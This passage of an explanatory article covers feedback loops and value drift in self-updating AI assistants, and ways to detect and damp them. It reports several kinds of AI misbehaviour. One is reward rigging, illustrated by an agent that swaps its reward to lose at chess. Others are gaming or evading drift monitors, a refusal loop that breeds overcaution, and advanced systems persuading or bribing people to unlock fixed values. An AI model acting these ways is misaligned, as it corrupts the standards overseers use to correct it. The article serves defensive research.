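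When the goal was happiness, some runs showed patterns like those that feedback loops produce. Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then criticised that identity and became the Gardener, and it returned to earlier identities every four or five versions. GPT-5.1 kept granting itself new permissions to feel good, and one prompt had reached about 2,800 words when the limit ended the run.

The models' stated values were steadier. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, starting with the first prompt, and they persisted through GPT-4o's 101 versions. No model adopted a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power-seeking. However, in 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had included. The words are an imperfect guide to the values. When Claude Sonnet once cut its prompt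 to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", it may have valued helpfulness as much as before.

This only weakly supports the idea that agents protect their values. The Claude models rejected drafts and stopped early, as an agent guarding its values would be expected to do. But so would an agent that saw no benefit in more editing, which is the reason the models gave. Nothing rewarded a model for giving up a value, so the runs did not test the trade-off behind a Schelling shift.

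The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the same underlying model wrote and judged every version. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any editing, each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than the other models' answers. The stable values may therefore have come from the weights. In the hardware assistant, the update retrains part of the judge, so the standard it applies can change.

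Three runs per combination are too few to show that a model always stops. A model that stops in 60% of runs would still stop in all three about a fifth of the time. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The study measured the wording of the prompts, which may not match how the models would behave. For example, the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer malicious requests once it had a memory, but it might have described its values in the same words before and after.

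## Detecting loops

Engineers can look for loops by mapping which parts of a system affect which others, measuring how strongly, and watching for accumulated change after launch. These methods are more direct than reading the system's prompts or rules, whose wording may not show a change in its values.

### Mapping the paths of influence

The map has an arrow from each part to every part it directly affects. It extends the triggering graph, which covers written rules, to include learned components and people. The table lists the arrows an engineer could find in the code of a simple version of the hardware assistant, where only the judge reads the memory.

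| Part | Directly affects | How |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | classifier, memory | refusals become harmful examples; the software stores conversations |
| Classifier | itself, memory, judge | its scores cause refusals; the judge subtracts its harm score |
| Memory | judge | the judge predicts ratings from it |
| Judge | rules | it selects the edits |
| Customers | classifier, memory | they supply questions and ratings |

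To find possible loops, the engineer picks one part and lists everything it can reach by following arrows, then everything that can reach it. The parts on both lists form a group called a *strongly connected component*. If the engineer starts from the rules, the group contains the rules, classifier, memory and judge. Every loop lies within a single group. Customers seem to be outside this one because no arrow leads to them.

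But customers react to the assistant's answers. Someone who gets two refusals may reword the question or stop asking, and people who dislike short answers may go elsewhere and leave no more ratings. The table lacks arrows from the rules and the classifier to customers. Adding them puts all five parts in one group and raises the number of distinct loops from four to nine. An engineer could easily miss these two arrows because the influence doesn't pass through code. Such effects may also take time to appear, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out.

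As in a triggering graph, a cycle shows only that a loop is possible. The engineer can also mark the arrows along which an increase in one part causes a decrease in the next. A loop with an odd number of these arrows is correcting, and any other loop is reinforcing.

### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* adds an objective to the map by marking which variables are an agent's decisions, which are the utilities it maximises, and which are neither. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable as a means to higher utility only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to the utility.

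In one example, a recommender chooses posts to get more clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect clicks, so the recommender may have a reason to manipulate opinions. One proposed fix is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Changing users' opinions then no longer affects the reward, which removes the incentive to manipulate them.

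However, this test detects only incentives, so it misses side effects such as the refusal loop. No path leads from tomorrow's classifier to the score that tonight's judge gives an edit, so the judge has no incentive to make the classifier stricter.

Causal influence diagrams can't contain cycles, so the engineer has to unroll a loop in time, with separate nodes for Monday's rules, Tuesday's classifier and Wednesday's rules. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) do this for a reward function that an agent can alter. They warn that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible influence. A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the engineer knows the causes.

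Even a correct diagram can become outdated when the training method changes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Under ordinary training, the program did not learn to exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the measure of error stayed the same, the program often learned to predict more than 0.5, because the outer loop selected copies that had made their own later predictions easier.

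Something similar could happen if each hardware shop ran its own assistant and the shops all copied the one with the best ratings every month. An assistant that had driven away its most critical customers might get the best ratings, even though no nightly judge had changed.

### Measuring the gain on a copy

The map shows where a change could return, but not how much of it does. To measure the gain, an engineer makes two copies of the system, makes a small, known change to one, and then updates both once. The gain is the difference between the copies after the update divided by the original difference. In the refusal loop, the engineer could mark 10 answered questions per 1,000 as refused in one copy's records. If that copy refuses 11 more questions per 1,000 than the other after the update, the gain is 1.1.

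Sampling noise can easily hide such a gain. Suppose each copy refuses about 10% of questions and answers its own random sample of 1,000. By chance, the difference in refusals would have a standard deviation of about 13, which gives the gain a standard error of about 1.3. In 19 tests out of 20, a true gain of 1.1 would be measured as between −1.5 and 3.7. Each copy would need about 720,000 questions to separate a gain of 1.1 from 1 by two standard errors.

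Asking both copies the same questions reduces the noise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the changed copy refuses 16 that the other answers and answers 5 that the other refuses. The error in the gain is then about 0.46, and 84,000 questions would be enough. A larger initial change would also help, but the test would then measure the gain further from the system's present state, where it may be different.

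Another option is to let the loop amplify the difference. After ten updates, 10 extra refusals become 26 if the gain is 1.1 but stay at 10 if it is 1. About 3,000 questions per copy are enough to tell these two cases apart, even if the copies are asked different questions. But accidental differences, such as the edits that each copy's language model happens to propose, also grow.

The engineer therefore also needs pairs of copies with no deliberate change, to see how far they drift apart by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls the equivalent check for a single model a *null test*. Two samples from the same model should show no difference, so any difference is noise.

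Changing one part and measuring only that part can also make an unstable system look safe. Suppose a change passes from the rules to the classifier, then to the judge, and back to the rules, and each step takes one night and multiplies the change by 1.2. After one night, the gain measured at the rules is 0 because the change has only reached the classifier. On the third night, it returns to the rules 1.73 times as large.

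Measuring every part after every test avoids this mistake. For the four parts inside the software, four tests, each changing one part, give the 16 entries of the influence matrix. The matrix's spectral radius then shows whether small changes will grow. The engineer can measure the rules and the classifier in different units, because rescaling a part does not change the spectral radius.

### Adding noise to a live system

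Customers cannot be copied, and records of their past behavior do not show how they would react to new answers. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) therefore measure feedback in the running system. They add a small random number to each published prediction and check whether it correlates with the next prediction for the same item. Because the random numbers are independent of everything else, only feedback can connect them to later predictions, whatever path the feedback takes.

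If the feedback is linear, the slope of the next prediction against the added noise estimates the gain. Its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{natural}}}{\sigma_{\text{added}}\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{natural}}$ is the standard deviation of the next predictions without the noise, $\sigma_{\text{added}}$ is that of the noise, and $n$ is the number of items. With values of 0.2 and 0.02, the error is 0.32 for 1,000 items and 0.03 for 100,000. Using today's prediction to explain part of the natural variation reduces the error further.

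The same method can reveal unknown users of a prediction. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes giving other engineering teams only the noisy version of the prediction. If feedback appears, some team may be using it in a way that nobody reported.

Wager and colleagues tested their method on a search engine's classifier by adding simulated feedback to historical records. They recovered its approximate shape, but the trial does not show whether the method would find a real loop.

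The method would probably miss most of the refusal loop because it assumes that the noise in one item's prediction affects only that item's next prediction. In the refusal loop, each refusal makes the retrained classifier stricter about many similar questions. Independent noise raises about as many scores as it lowers, so its effects on the classifier largely cancel. The company could detect this loop by giving each shop its own assistant and slightly raising all the harm scores in a random half of the shops.

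### Watching for accumulated change

Suppose the shops set an alarm for any update that changes the share of refused questions by more than 2 percentage points. Fifty updates that each added 1 point would raise refusals from 10% to 60% without setting off the alarm. A lower limit would cause too many false alarms. If every nightly check used a new sample of 1,000 questions, chance alone would change the result by more than 1 point on nearly half of the nights.

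The shops can solve this problem by keeping the launch version as a frozen reference and comparing each new version with it. Fifty steps of 1 point then appear as a difference of 50 points. With a limit of 5 points on the total, the alarm would go off at about the sixth update.

A *cumulative sum* alarm works without the old version. It adds up the changes, subtracts a small allowance for each update, and resets to zero if the total becomes negative. With an allowance of 0.5 points and a limit of 5, it would go off at the eleventh update. A steady drift of 0.4 points per update is below the allowance and would never set it off, even though the drift adds up to 20 points over fifty updates.

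The reference also has to predate the drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for alarms meant to detect declining reasoning in long conversations. The decline began with the first turn, so the alarms' reference already included it. One cumulative sum alarm, developed on GPT-4o-mini, detected 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold alarm detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also went off in 6 of the 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of the 12 with Gemma.

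The test questions must stay out of both training and the selection of updates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines loops that kept changes based on scores on a small set of questions, and compares the improvement measured on that set with the improvement on 300 separate questions. With 16 selection questions, the improvement on the separate questions averaged 6.2 points, and the loops' own figure was 10.8 points too high. With 256 selection questions, the loops' figure was 1.8 points too high. When the set is small, a version is more likely to be selected because of a lucky score, which inflates the measured improvement.

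Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, fifty independent checks of an unchanged system have a 92% chance of producing at least one. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a way to divide one overall error allowance among an unlimited series of tests, with each later test getting a smaller share and therefore needing stronger evidence.

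For qualities that are hard to count, such as frankness, people or a separate model can compare old and new answers blind, as in Stroganov's audit of self-edited prompts. Each version might beat the previous one and still lose to the first, so the comparison should include the launch version.

Combining several qualities into one score can hide a change. In a preliminary test of seven qualities, Kaplan found clear shifts in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score did not change. Kaplan then fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got worse as the share of harmful advice rose. An assistant therefore needs testing in both settings if its operator can turn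 off reasoning to save money.

When an alarm goes off, engineers need to know which part of the update caused the change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping records of rejected changes as well as accepted ones. Such records could show whether the hardware assistant's judge had rejected safer rules or never received any.

### SAHOO and the Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) combined a frozen reference with automatic stopping rules in *SAHOO*. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with 189 tasks split equally among programming, truthful answering and school mathematics. For each task, the model answered, received feedback in a new prompt and tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

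Their *Goal Drift Index* (GDI) measures how far the latest answer has moved from the first:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{format}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

The first term compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The second compares word frequencies, and the third compares features such as length, lists and blocks of code. The fourth measures how far the embeddings of recent answers have moved as a group. The researchers fitted the weights to human judgements of which answers had drifted, using 18 calibration tasks.

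A run stopped when any of these conditions held:

- The index exceeded 0.44.
- Quality changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains was too high.
- The answer met none of its explicit constraints, such as a ban on invented facts.
- The run reached its maximum number of cycles.

| Tasks | Quality at first | Quality at the end | Average index | Constraint violations |
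|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that a model can improve itself while staying aligned, but they had no comparison group without monitoring, so they could not confirm that such a group would have drifted much more, as they expect. The model also improved its answers through prompts, so the results may not apply to a system that retrains its own judge.

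The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many runs converged. It describes 173 of the 189 tasks as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The correct percentage for 173 tasks is 91.5%, while 27.5% would be 52 tasks. The 27.5% figure is probably more than a typing error, because a figure caption also says that 72.5% of tasks failed to converge. The rates for the three kinds of task imply a third total, 172. The paper also counts 3,780 cycles, which is 20 for every task, although it reports that the average run converged before the ninth cycle. Only the original data could settle which figures are right.

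A more basic problem is that the index mostly measures the form and general content of answers, which can change without values changing. An assistant's index rises if it starts using bulleted lists, even when its advice stays the same. Conversely, deleting the "not" from a safety warning hardly affects the length, format or word frequencies, and may barely move the embedding.

Large changes in meaning can also stay below the limit. If two answers have unrelated embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0), the first term contributes 0.19. If they also share no words, the second contributes 0.12. The total is 0.31, so the index would reach the limit of 0.44 only if the format or the group of recent answers also changed enough.

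The explicit constraints came closer to measuring values. In the truthfulness tasks, they caught 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence, while the average index stayed well below its limit.

### What defeats these methods

A monitor that learns from the system it watches may fail to detect drift. Suppose an alarm compares the current refusal rate with the average rate after the previous ten updates. If the rate rises by 1 point per update, the difference stays at 5.5 points, so an alarm with a limit of 6 points will never go off. The hardware assistant's classifier would be an even worse monitor, because it learns to label every refusal as justified.

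A frozen monitor avoids this but can still have blind spots. Kaplan argues that a judge's constant errors cancel when it compares a model before and after a change, unless the judge can't detect any part of the change. An update can also change how often the judge errs, for example by making answers sound more confident. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore proposes checking the judge against a more trusted procedure for every new version, but tests the idea only in a statistical simulation.

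A drift measure also becomes less reliable once the update step optimises it. If the hardware assistant's judge subtracted the Goal Drift Index from each edit's score, it would favour edits that changed the advice but kept the familiar wording. This can happen even if the alarm is used only to block bad edits. If it misses 5% of them and the update step proposes another edit after each rejection, the chance that at least one of 20 independent bad proposals passes is 64%. Lonkar treats a test sample as used up once its results have influenced a new proposal, so the next version needs new questions.

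An improvement can look like drift. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. If the launch version wrongly answered 30 of 1,000 dangerous questions and an update makes it refuse all 30, the measure is 3%. It would also be 3% if the update made the assistant refuse 30 of 1,000 harmless questions it used to answer. Someone has to read the changed answers to tell the two cases apart.

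Engineers can make this easier by deciding beforehand what should improve and what must stay the same. Lonkar compares the qualities that should improve with the current version, and those that must stay the same with a fixed reference. The hardware shops could then welcome shorter answers but treat any loss of solvent warnings as a fault. This works only for qualities the engineers thought to list.

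## Preventing and damping loops

Once engineers find a harmful loop, they can cut it, weaken it, tie it to outside data, or screen the edits that pass through it. Each of these measures makes the system harder to change, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

### Protected layers and ordered editing rights

The surest way to stop a loop is to remove one of its arrows. EURISKO's protected code did this, and a judge that the system cannot train does it for a learned component. *Ordered editing rights* extend the idea to a whole system. Every part gets a level, and no level may change the level that evaluates it. The hardware shops might choose these levels:

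| Level | Part | Who or what changes it | Standard for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Policy on dangerous advice | the owners, once a year | their own judgement and outside advice |
| 3 | Judge, including the classifier | engineers, once a month | the policy |
| 2 | Rules | the nightly update | the judge |
| 1 | Answers and memory | the language model | the rules |

File permissions alone cannot enforce this order, because it has to cover data as well as code. The refusal loop, for example, reaches the classifier through its training data. To keep refusals from turning into labels, staff could label a random sample of customers' questions without seeing whether the assistant refused them, and the classifier could train on those labels alone. The judge would also have to use ratings from a separate panel of customers instead of predicting them from the assistant's own memory.

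Some feedback remains because customers still react to the assistant's answers and change what they ask. The owners are also part of the loop if they revise the policy after reading summaries the assistant wrote.

### Learning a reward without influencing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what it would take for an agent to learn its reward function while acting on it, without being able to affect what it learns. They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it has the form

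$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $h$ is the agent's full history of actions and observations, and $\mu$ is a possible environment. The agent's actions can change its beliefs about which environment it is in, but not which reward functions go with each environment. A weaker condition, *unriggable*, requires only that the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over possible outcomes, does not depend on its actions.

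Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference between uninfluenceable and riggable processes with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals a settled fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child asks the mother to get the larger reward.

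The process can also be unriggable but open to influence. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. But whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its career.

An example from chess shows why this gap matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

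Riggable processes can lead to worse results. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. In a small simulation where both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. Its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money and expected 4.9 points. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1 points when it could have earned 0.9.

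Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any such process uninfluenceable. An agent that maximises whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If its instruction refers instead to the reward that someone *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The hardware shops could approximate this by keeping one branch without the assistant and training the judge on how customers there rate the staff's answers.

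An uninfluenceable process would prevent accidental loops as well as deliberate manipulation, since nothing the system did could shift its standard. But people would probably have to give up modifying the process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process open to such changes will almost certainly be riggable, because an agent that can affect the people can affect the changes they make.

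### Smaller updates, slower judges and a pull towards a reference

If the shops want ratings to keep shaping the rules, they have to weaken the loop rather than remove it. One way is to carry out only a fraction $s$ of each proposed change, which changes the loop's gain from $g$ to $1 - s(1-g)$. With half-size updates, an overcorrecting loop with a gain of −1.2 drops to −0.1 and settles almost at once. A reinforcing loop with a gain of 1.1 drops only to 1.05, and any fraction above zero leaves it above 1. Smaller updates can therefore stop overshooting but only slow a runaway loop. Updating every week instead of every night also slows a runaway loop, unless the larger batch of refusals raises the gain of each update.

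Letting the judge change more slowly than the rest of the system has the same limits. In the earlier example where the rules and the classifier reinforced each other, deviations grew by 30% a night, and they still grow by about 6% a night if the classifier makes only a tenth of its usual change. In the example where the two pushed in opposite directions and the swings grew by 3% a night, the same slowdown makes the swings die out.

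A pull towards a frozen reference works against slow drift too. Suppose every update adds a bias of 0.01 to some value, such as how cautious the assistant is on a scale from 0 to 1. After 100 updates the bias has carried the value from one end of the scale to the other. Now suppose each update also removes a tenth of the current distance $x$ from the launch version:

$$x' = x - 0.1x + 0.01.$$

The value stops moving when $0.1x = 0.01$, at an offset of 0.1. It is about two thirds of the way there after ten or eleven updates, and each later update moves it less. In general, the offset is the bias divided by the pull.

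For a loop, the order of the steps matters. The table assumes that the reference is the loop's own fixed point.

| Remedy | Gain of 1.1 becomes | Gain of −1.2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half-size updates | 1.05 | −0.1 |
| Pull of 0.2, based on the distance before the update | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Pull of 0.2, based on the distance after the update | 0.88 | −0.96 |

Either pull stops the runaway. But if engineers calculate the pull from the distance before the update, it makes an existing overcorrection worse. Calculating it from the distance after the update avoids this.

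### What leakage cured in adaptive control

Control engineers call this kind of pull *leakage*, or σ-modification. They developed it for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while running. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a simple case:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \Gamma y^2 - \sigma\theta.$$

The controller adjusts the setting $\theta$ to hold $y$ at zero, with learning speed $\Gamma$ and leakage $\sigma$. Because $y^2$ is never negative, the setting can rise but never fall without the leakage term, and a lasting disturbance can push it up indefinitely. If $\Gamma y^2$ averages 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the setting stays near 0.1, as the assistant's caution did.

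According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), a controller that works perfectly without disturbances can let a parameter drift to minus infinity when there is even a bounded disturbance. Correction terms such as leakage prevent this drift by keeping the parameters within limits. The equivalent in machine learning is to add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the loss. *Regret Analysis* (2025) uses a version that pulls an estimate back only when it leaves a permitted region. A value system could do the same, letting its values change freely within agreed limits.

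Leakage pulls settings towards their launch values whether or not those values are correct, so it can make the settings worse. Suppose the assistant's caution should be 0.5 higher than at launch, and each update closes 20% of the remaining gap while leakage removes 10% of the increase so far. The increase, $x$, settles where $0.2(0.5 - x) = 0.1x$, at about 0.33. A third of the correction never happens, however long the system runs.

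The pull itself can also cause errors. Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, found that leakage alone can produce *bursting*, in which long quiet periods alternate with short spells of large errors. Something similar could happen to an assistant that gets seasonal questions. If nobody asks about deck varnish all winter, no new evidence opposes the pull, and the assistant gradually loses a warning it learned last summer. When people ask again in spring, the errors suddenly return.

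Freezing updates once a system performs well avoids a permanent pull on its parameters. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a vibrating beam. Their controller stops adapting when a running average of the vibration stays low and starts again if the average rises. Performance held with this rule, but without it the controller kept adjusting itself after suppressing the vibration and got worse.

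Damping a vibrating beam is easier than damping changes in a value system in one respect, because the controller can't alter the sensor that measures the vibration. An assistant that stopped updating its values whenever its own evaluator rated them acceptable would keep any error that the evaluator shared.

### Model collapse and outside data

A loop can also stay near its starting point if each round includes data that the system did not produce. The best evidence comes from studies of *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models progressively lose quality or variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. Rare kinds of example tend to disappear from the data, so later models cannot learn them.

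Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether model collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when they replaced the old stories with the new ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

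The larger training set did not explain the difference. In a control experiment, the training set grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation helped image models less clearly. Their error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared, whereas with replacement they ended up producing essentially a single face.

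Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the pattern for a chain of simple linear models. When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of random error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulates instead, the batch from round $i$ makes up $1/i$ of the data, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to $1/i^2$. The total error stays bounded because the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65.

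Besides random error, a value system may have a bias that pushes every round in the same direction. The table compares the two in a simplified calculation that sets the first round's squared random error to 1 and the bias to 0.01 per round.

| Training data in each round | Random error after 100 rounds | Bias after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 100 | 1.00 |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 5.2 | 1.00 |
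| All earlier data, including the original | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Latest output plus 10% fresh human data | 5.3 | 0.10 |

Adding fresh human data has exactly the same effect on the bias as a pull of 0.1, so the bias levels off at the same value. Accumulating data keeps the bias lower over 100 rounds but doesn't limit it, and it passes 0.10 after about 12,000 rounds. The bias grows slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the data, and the hundredth is only 1%. For the same reason, a system that keeps all its data is slow to learn that customers now need different advice.

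Later work has found limits to the protection that accumulating data provides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs cases where collapse comes arbitrarily quickly even though all the data accumulate. These cases are artificial, since they require a tiny change in a parameter to produce a hugely different model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation still leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that truncation error alone is enough to make image-style generators drift away from the real distribution, even when they receive a fixed share of fresh real data in every round.

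According to reviews from the second half of 2026, how much outside data is enough depends on the case. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse, and that a high enough share of real data is critical. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set also matter. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", which *Position* (2025) shows researchers define so differently that the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another. The slowly worsening image models, for example, could be classified either way.

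The source of training data may matter more than whether a model wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable, but it collapses if an unstable source influences it, directly or through other models. Engineers could therefore map how models influence one another to decide which data count as outside data.

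All of this work measures how well models reproduce a distribution, so applying it to values takes an extra step. The anchor for a value system would be human judgements that the system hasn't shaped. Users' star ratings of the assistant do not qualify, because users are reacting to its answers.

### Proof, trust in successors and statistical tests

Screening tries to keep bad edits out of the loop but leaves the loop itself intact. The strictest screen is the proof that a Gödel machine must find before it rewrites itself. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, the machine works from axioms that describe its hardware, code and utility function. According to Schmidhuber's overview of AI's history and prospects, *2006* (2007), the machine may even destroy its proof searcher if it can prove that doing so raises utility.

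The proof is only as reliable as its axioms. To prove that a new rule about varnish improves the assistant, the machine would need axioms about how customers behave, and nobody has those. The utility function is also one of the axioms, so if it specifies the wrong goal, a valid proof can support an edit that serves that goal.

Handing over to an equally capable successor is a harder problem. Suppose the current version of a system acts only after proving from its axioms that an action is safe. Its successor will use the same axioms and test, but will be faster and face situations that nobody can list in advance. To approve the successor, the current version needs a general principle that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe.

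*Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, blocks this. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove $S$, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that the axioms already prove. To trust a successor with the same axioms, the current version would therefore have to prove every future action safe itself, which defeats the purpose of a successor. It can prove that a successor with suitably weaker axioms reasons reliably, but that successor can do the same only for a still weaker one, so the system loses reasoning power with every handover.

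A protected proof checker partly avoids the difficulty. If every version has to use the same checker, the designers, rather than the system, vouch for its reliability. Their trust rests on argument and experience, like people's trust in a calculator.

Statistical testing is a less demanding safeguard. The update step tries an edit on a sample of questions and accepts it if the results suggest that serious harm is unlikely. If 300 random questions produce no dangerous answers, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 safe answers in a row only about 5% of the time. A system that answers 1,000 questions a day could still give up to ten dangerous answers daily at that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 questions with no dangerous answers.

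The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the sample. If the edit changes who asks and what they ask, a test provides little information about next year's customers, whereas a proof of a general statement would still hold for them if its axioms were true.

### Metagoals

A system could instead have a goal about how its goals change. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes several such *metagoals* for human-level and more advanced AI. The simplest requires each change of goals to be smaller than the one before by a fixed factor $c < 1$:

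$$d(G_{t+N}, G_t) < c \; d(G_t, G_{t-N}).$$

$G_t$ is the set of goals at time $t$, $N$ is the interval between comparisons, and $d$ measures how far apart two sets of goals are. If the first change has size 0.1 and $c$ is 0.5, all the changes add up to less than 0.2.

Goertzel argues from this, with proof sketches, that the whole system behaves like a contraction on average and tends towards a single stable pattern, with small fluctuations from noise. The argument has a gap, because the contraction theorem requires an update that brings any two states closer together, while the metagoal shrinks only the successive steps of one system. Suppose two assistants start with caution levels of 0.2 and 0.8, and both move up by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. They approach 0.4 and 1.0, so both settle but remain 0.6 apart. The metagoal thus favours stability wherever the system is, including at a bad set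 of goals.

In more flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure $d$ can both change in progressively smaller steps, with the old measure used to judge the new one. Another family of metagoals, aimed at *moderated goal evolution*, lets goals keep changing at a limited speed but doesn't limit how far they move in total. At 0.05 a month, an assistant could cross the whole scale in 20 months without breaking the metagoal.

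Goertzel lists ways in which the argument could fail. The system may put too little effort into the metagoal, or noise may overwhelm it. The measure may not capture the quality that is drifting, and later self-modifications may circumvent the metagoal. For a system whose rules are written in plain English, the most immediate obstacle is finding any sensible measure.

### The price of stability

A protected layer preserves any mistakes in it. If the owners' policy lists a solvent as safe and new research shows it is not, the judge will keep rejecting rules that warn about it. Damping delays the repair even after somebody has found the mistake. If each nightly update closes 10% of the remaining gap, it takes 22 nights to make 90% of the correction.

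Slowing down only permissive changes, while letting cautious ones through at full speed, creates a new source of drift. If proposals to tighten and loosen the rules are equally common and equally large, but permissive ones take effect at a tenth of their size, each pair of proposals leaves the assistant stricter by 0.9 of a step, even though the evidence was balanced. An emergency restriction that expires after a month unless someone renews it would allow a fast response without this steady drift toward strictness.

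Rollback also has limits. Restoring earlier rules does little unless engineers also restore the classifier and memory. Even then, they can't take back advice a customer has already followed or text another model has already trained on, as with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

The best argument for fixed values is that a system whose values drift loses the ability to notice the drift. It judges its new values by those same values, so its approval is no evidence that they are good. A fixed standard gives people something to measure the system against, and it removes one target for anyone who wants to talk the system into worse conduct. The shops would lose little by never letting the system revise a rule such as the one against explaining how to mix cleaning products.

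The best argument for revisable values is that designers know least when they write the first version. They haven't seen the questions customers will ask, and a mistake in a fixed rule recurs in every conversation where the rule applies. Goertzel adds that human values are ambiguous and keep changing, that adaptable parts of a system will often find ways around immutable ones, and that an advanced system could persuade or bribe people to unlock the immutable parts. The last objection is a strong one, but it applies at least as much to metagoals, since people could be persuaded to remove those too.

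The case for fixing a value is strongest where a wrong change would do irreversible harm, and weakest where knowledge is still changing, as with product safety. Someone must still be able to amend the fixed values, and the system could influence its own values through that person, which is the difficulty Armstrong and colleagues identified. The shops can reduce this influence by having the owners read randomly chosen conversations instead of the assistant's summaries, and by setting amendment dates in advance, so that the assistant has no say in what evidence the owners see or when they decide.
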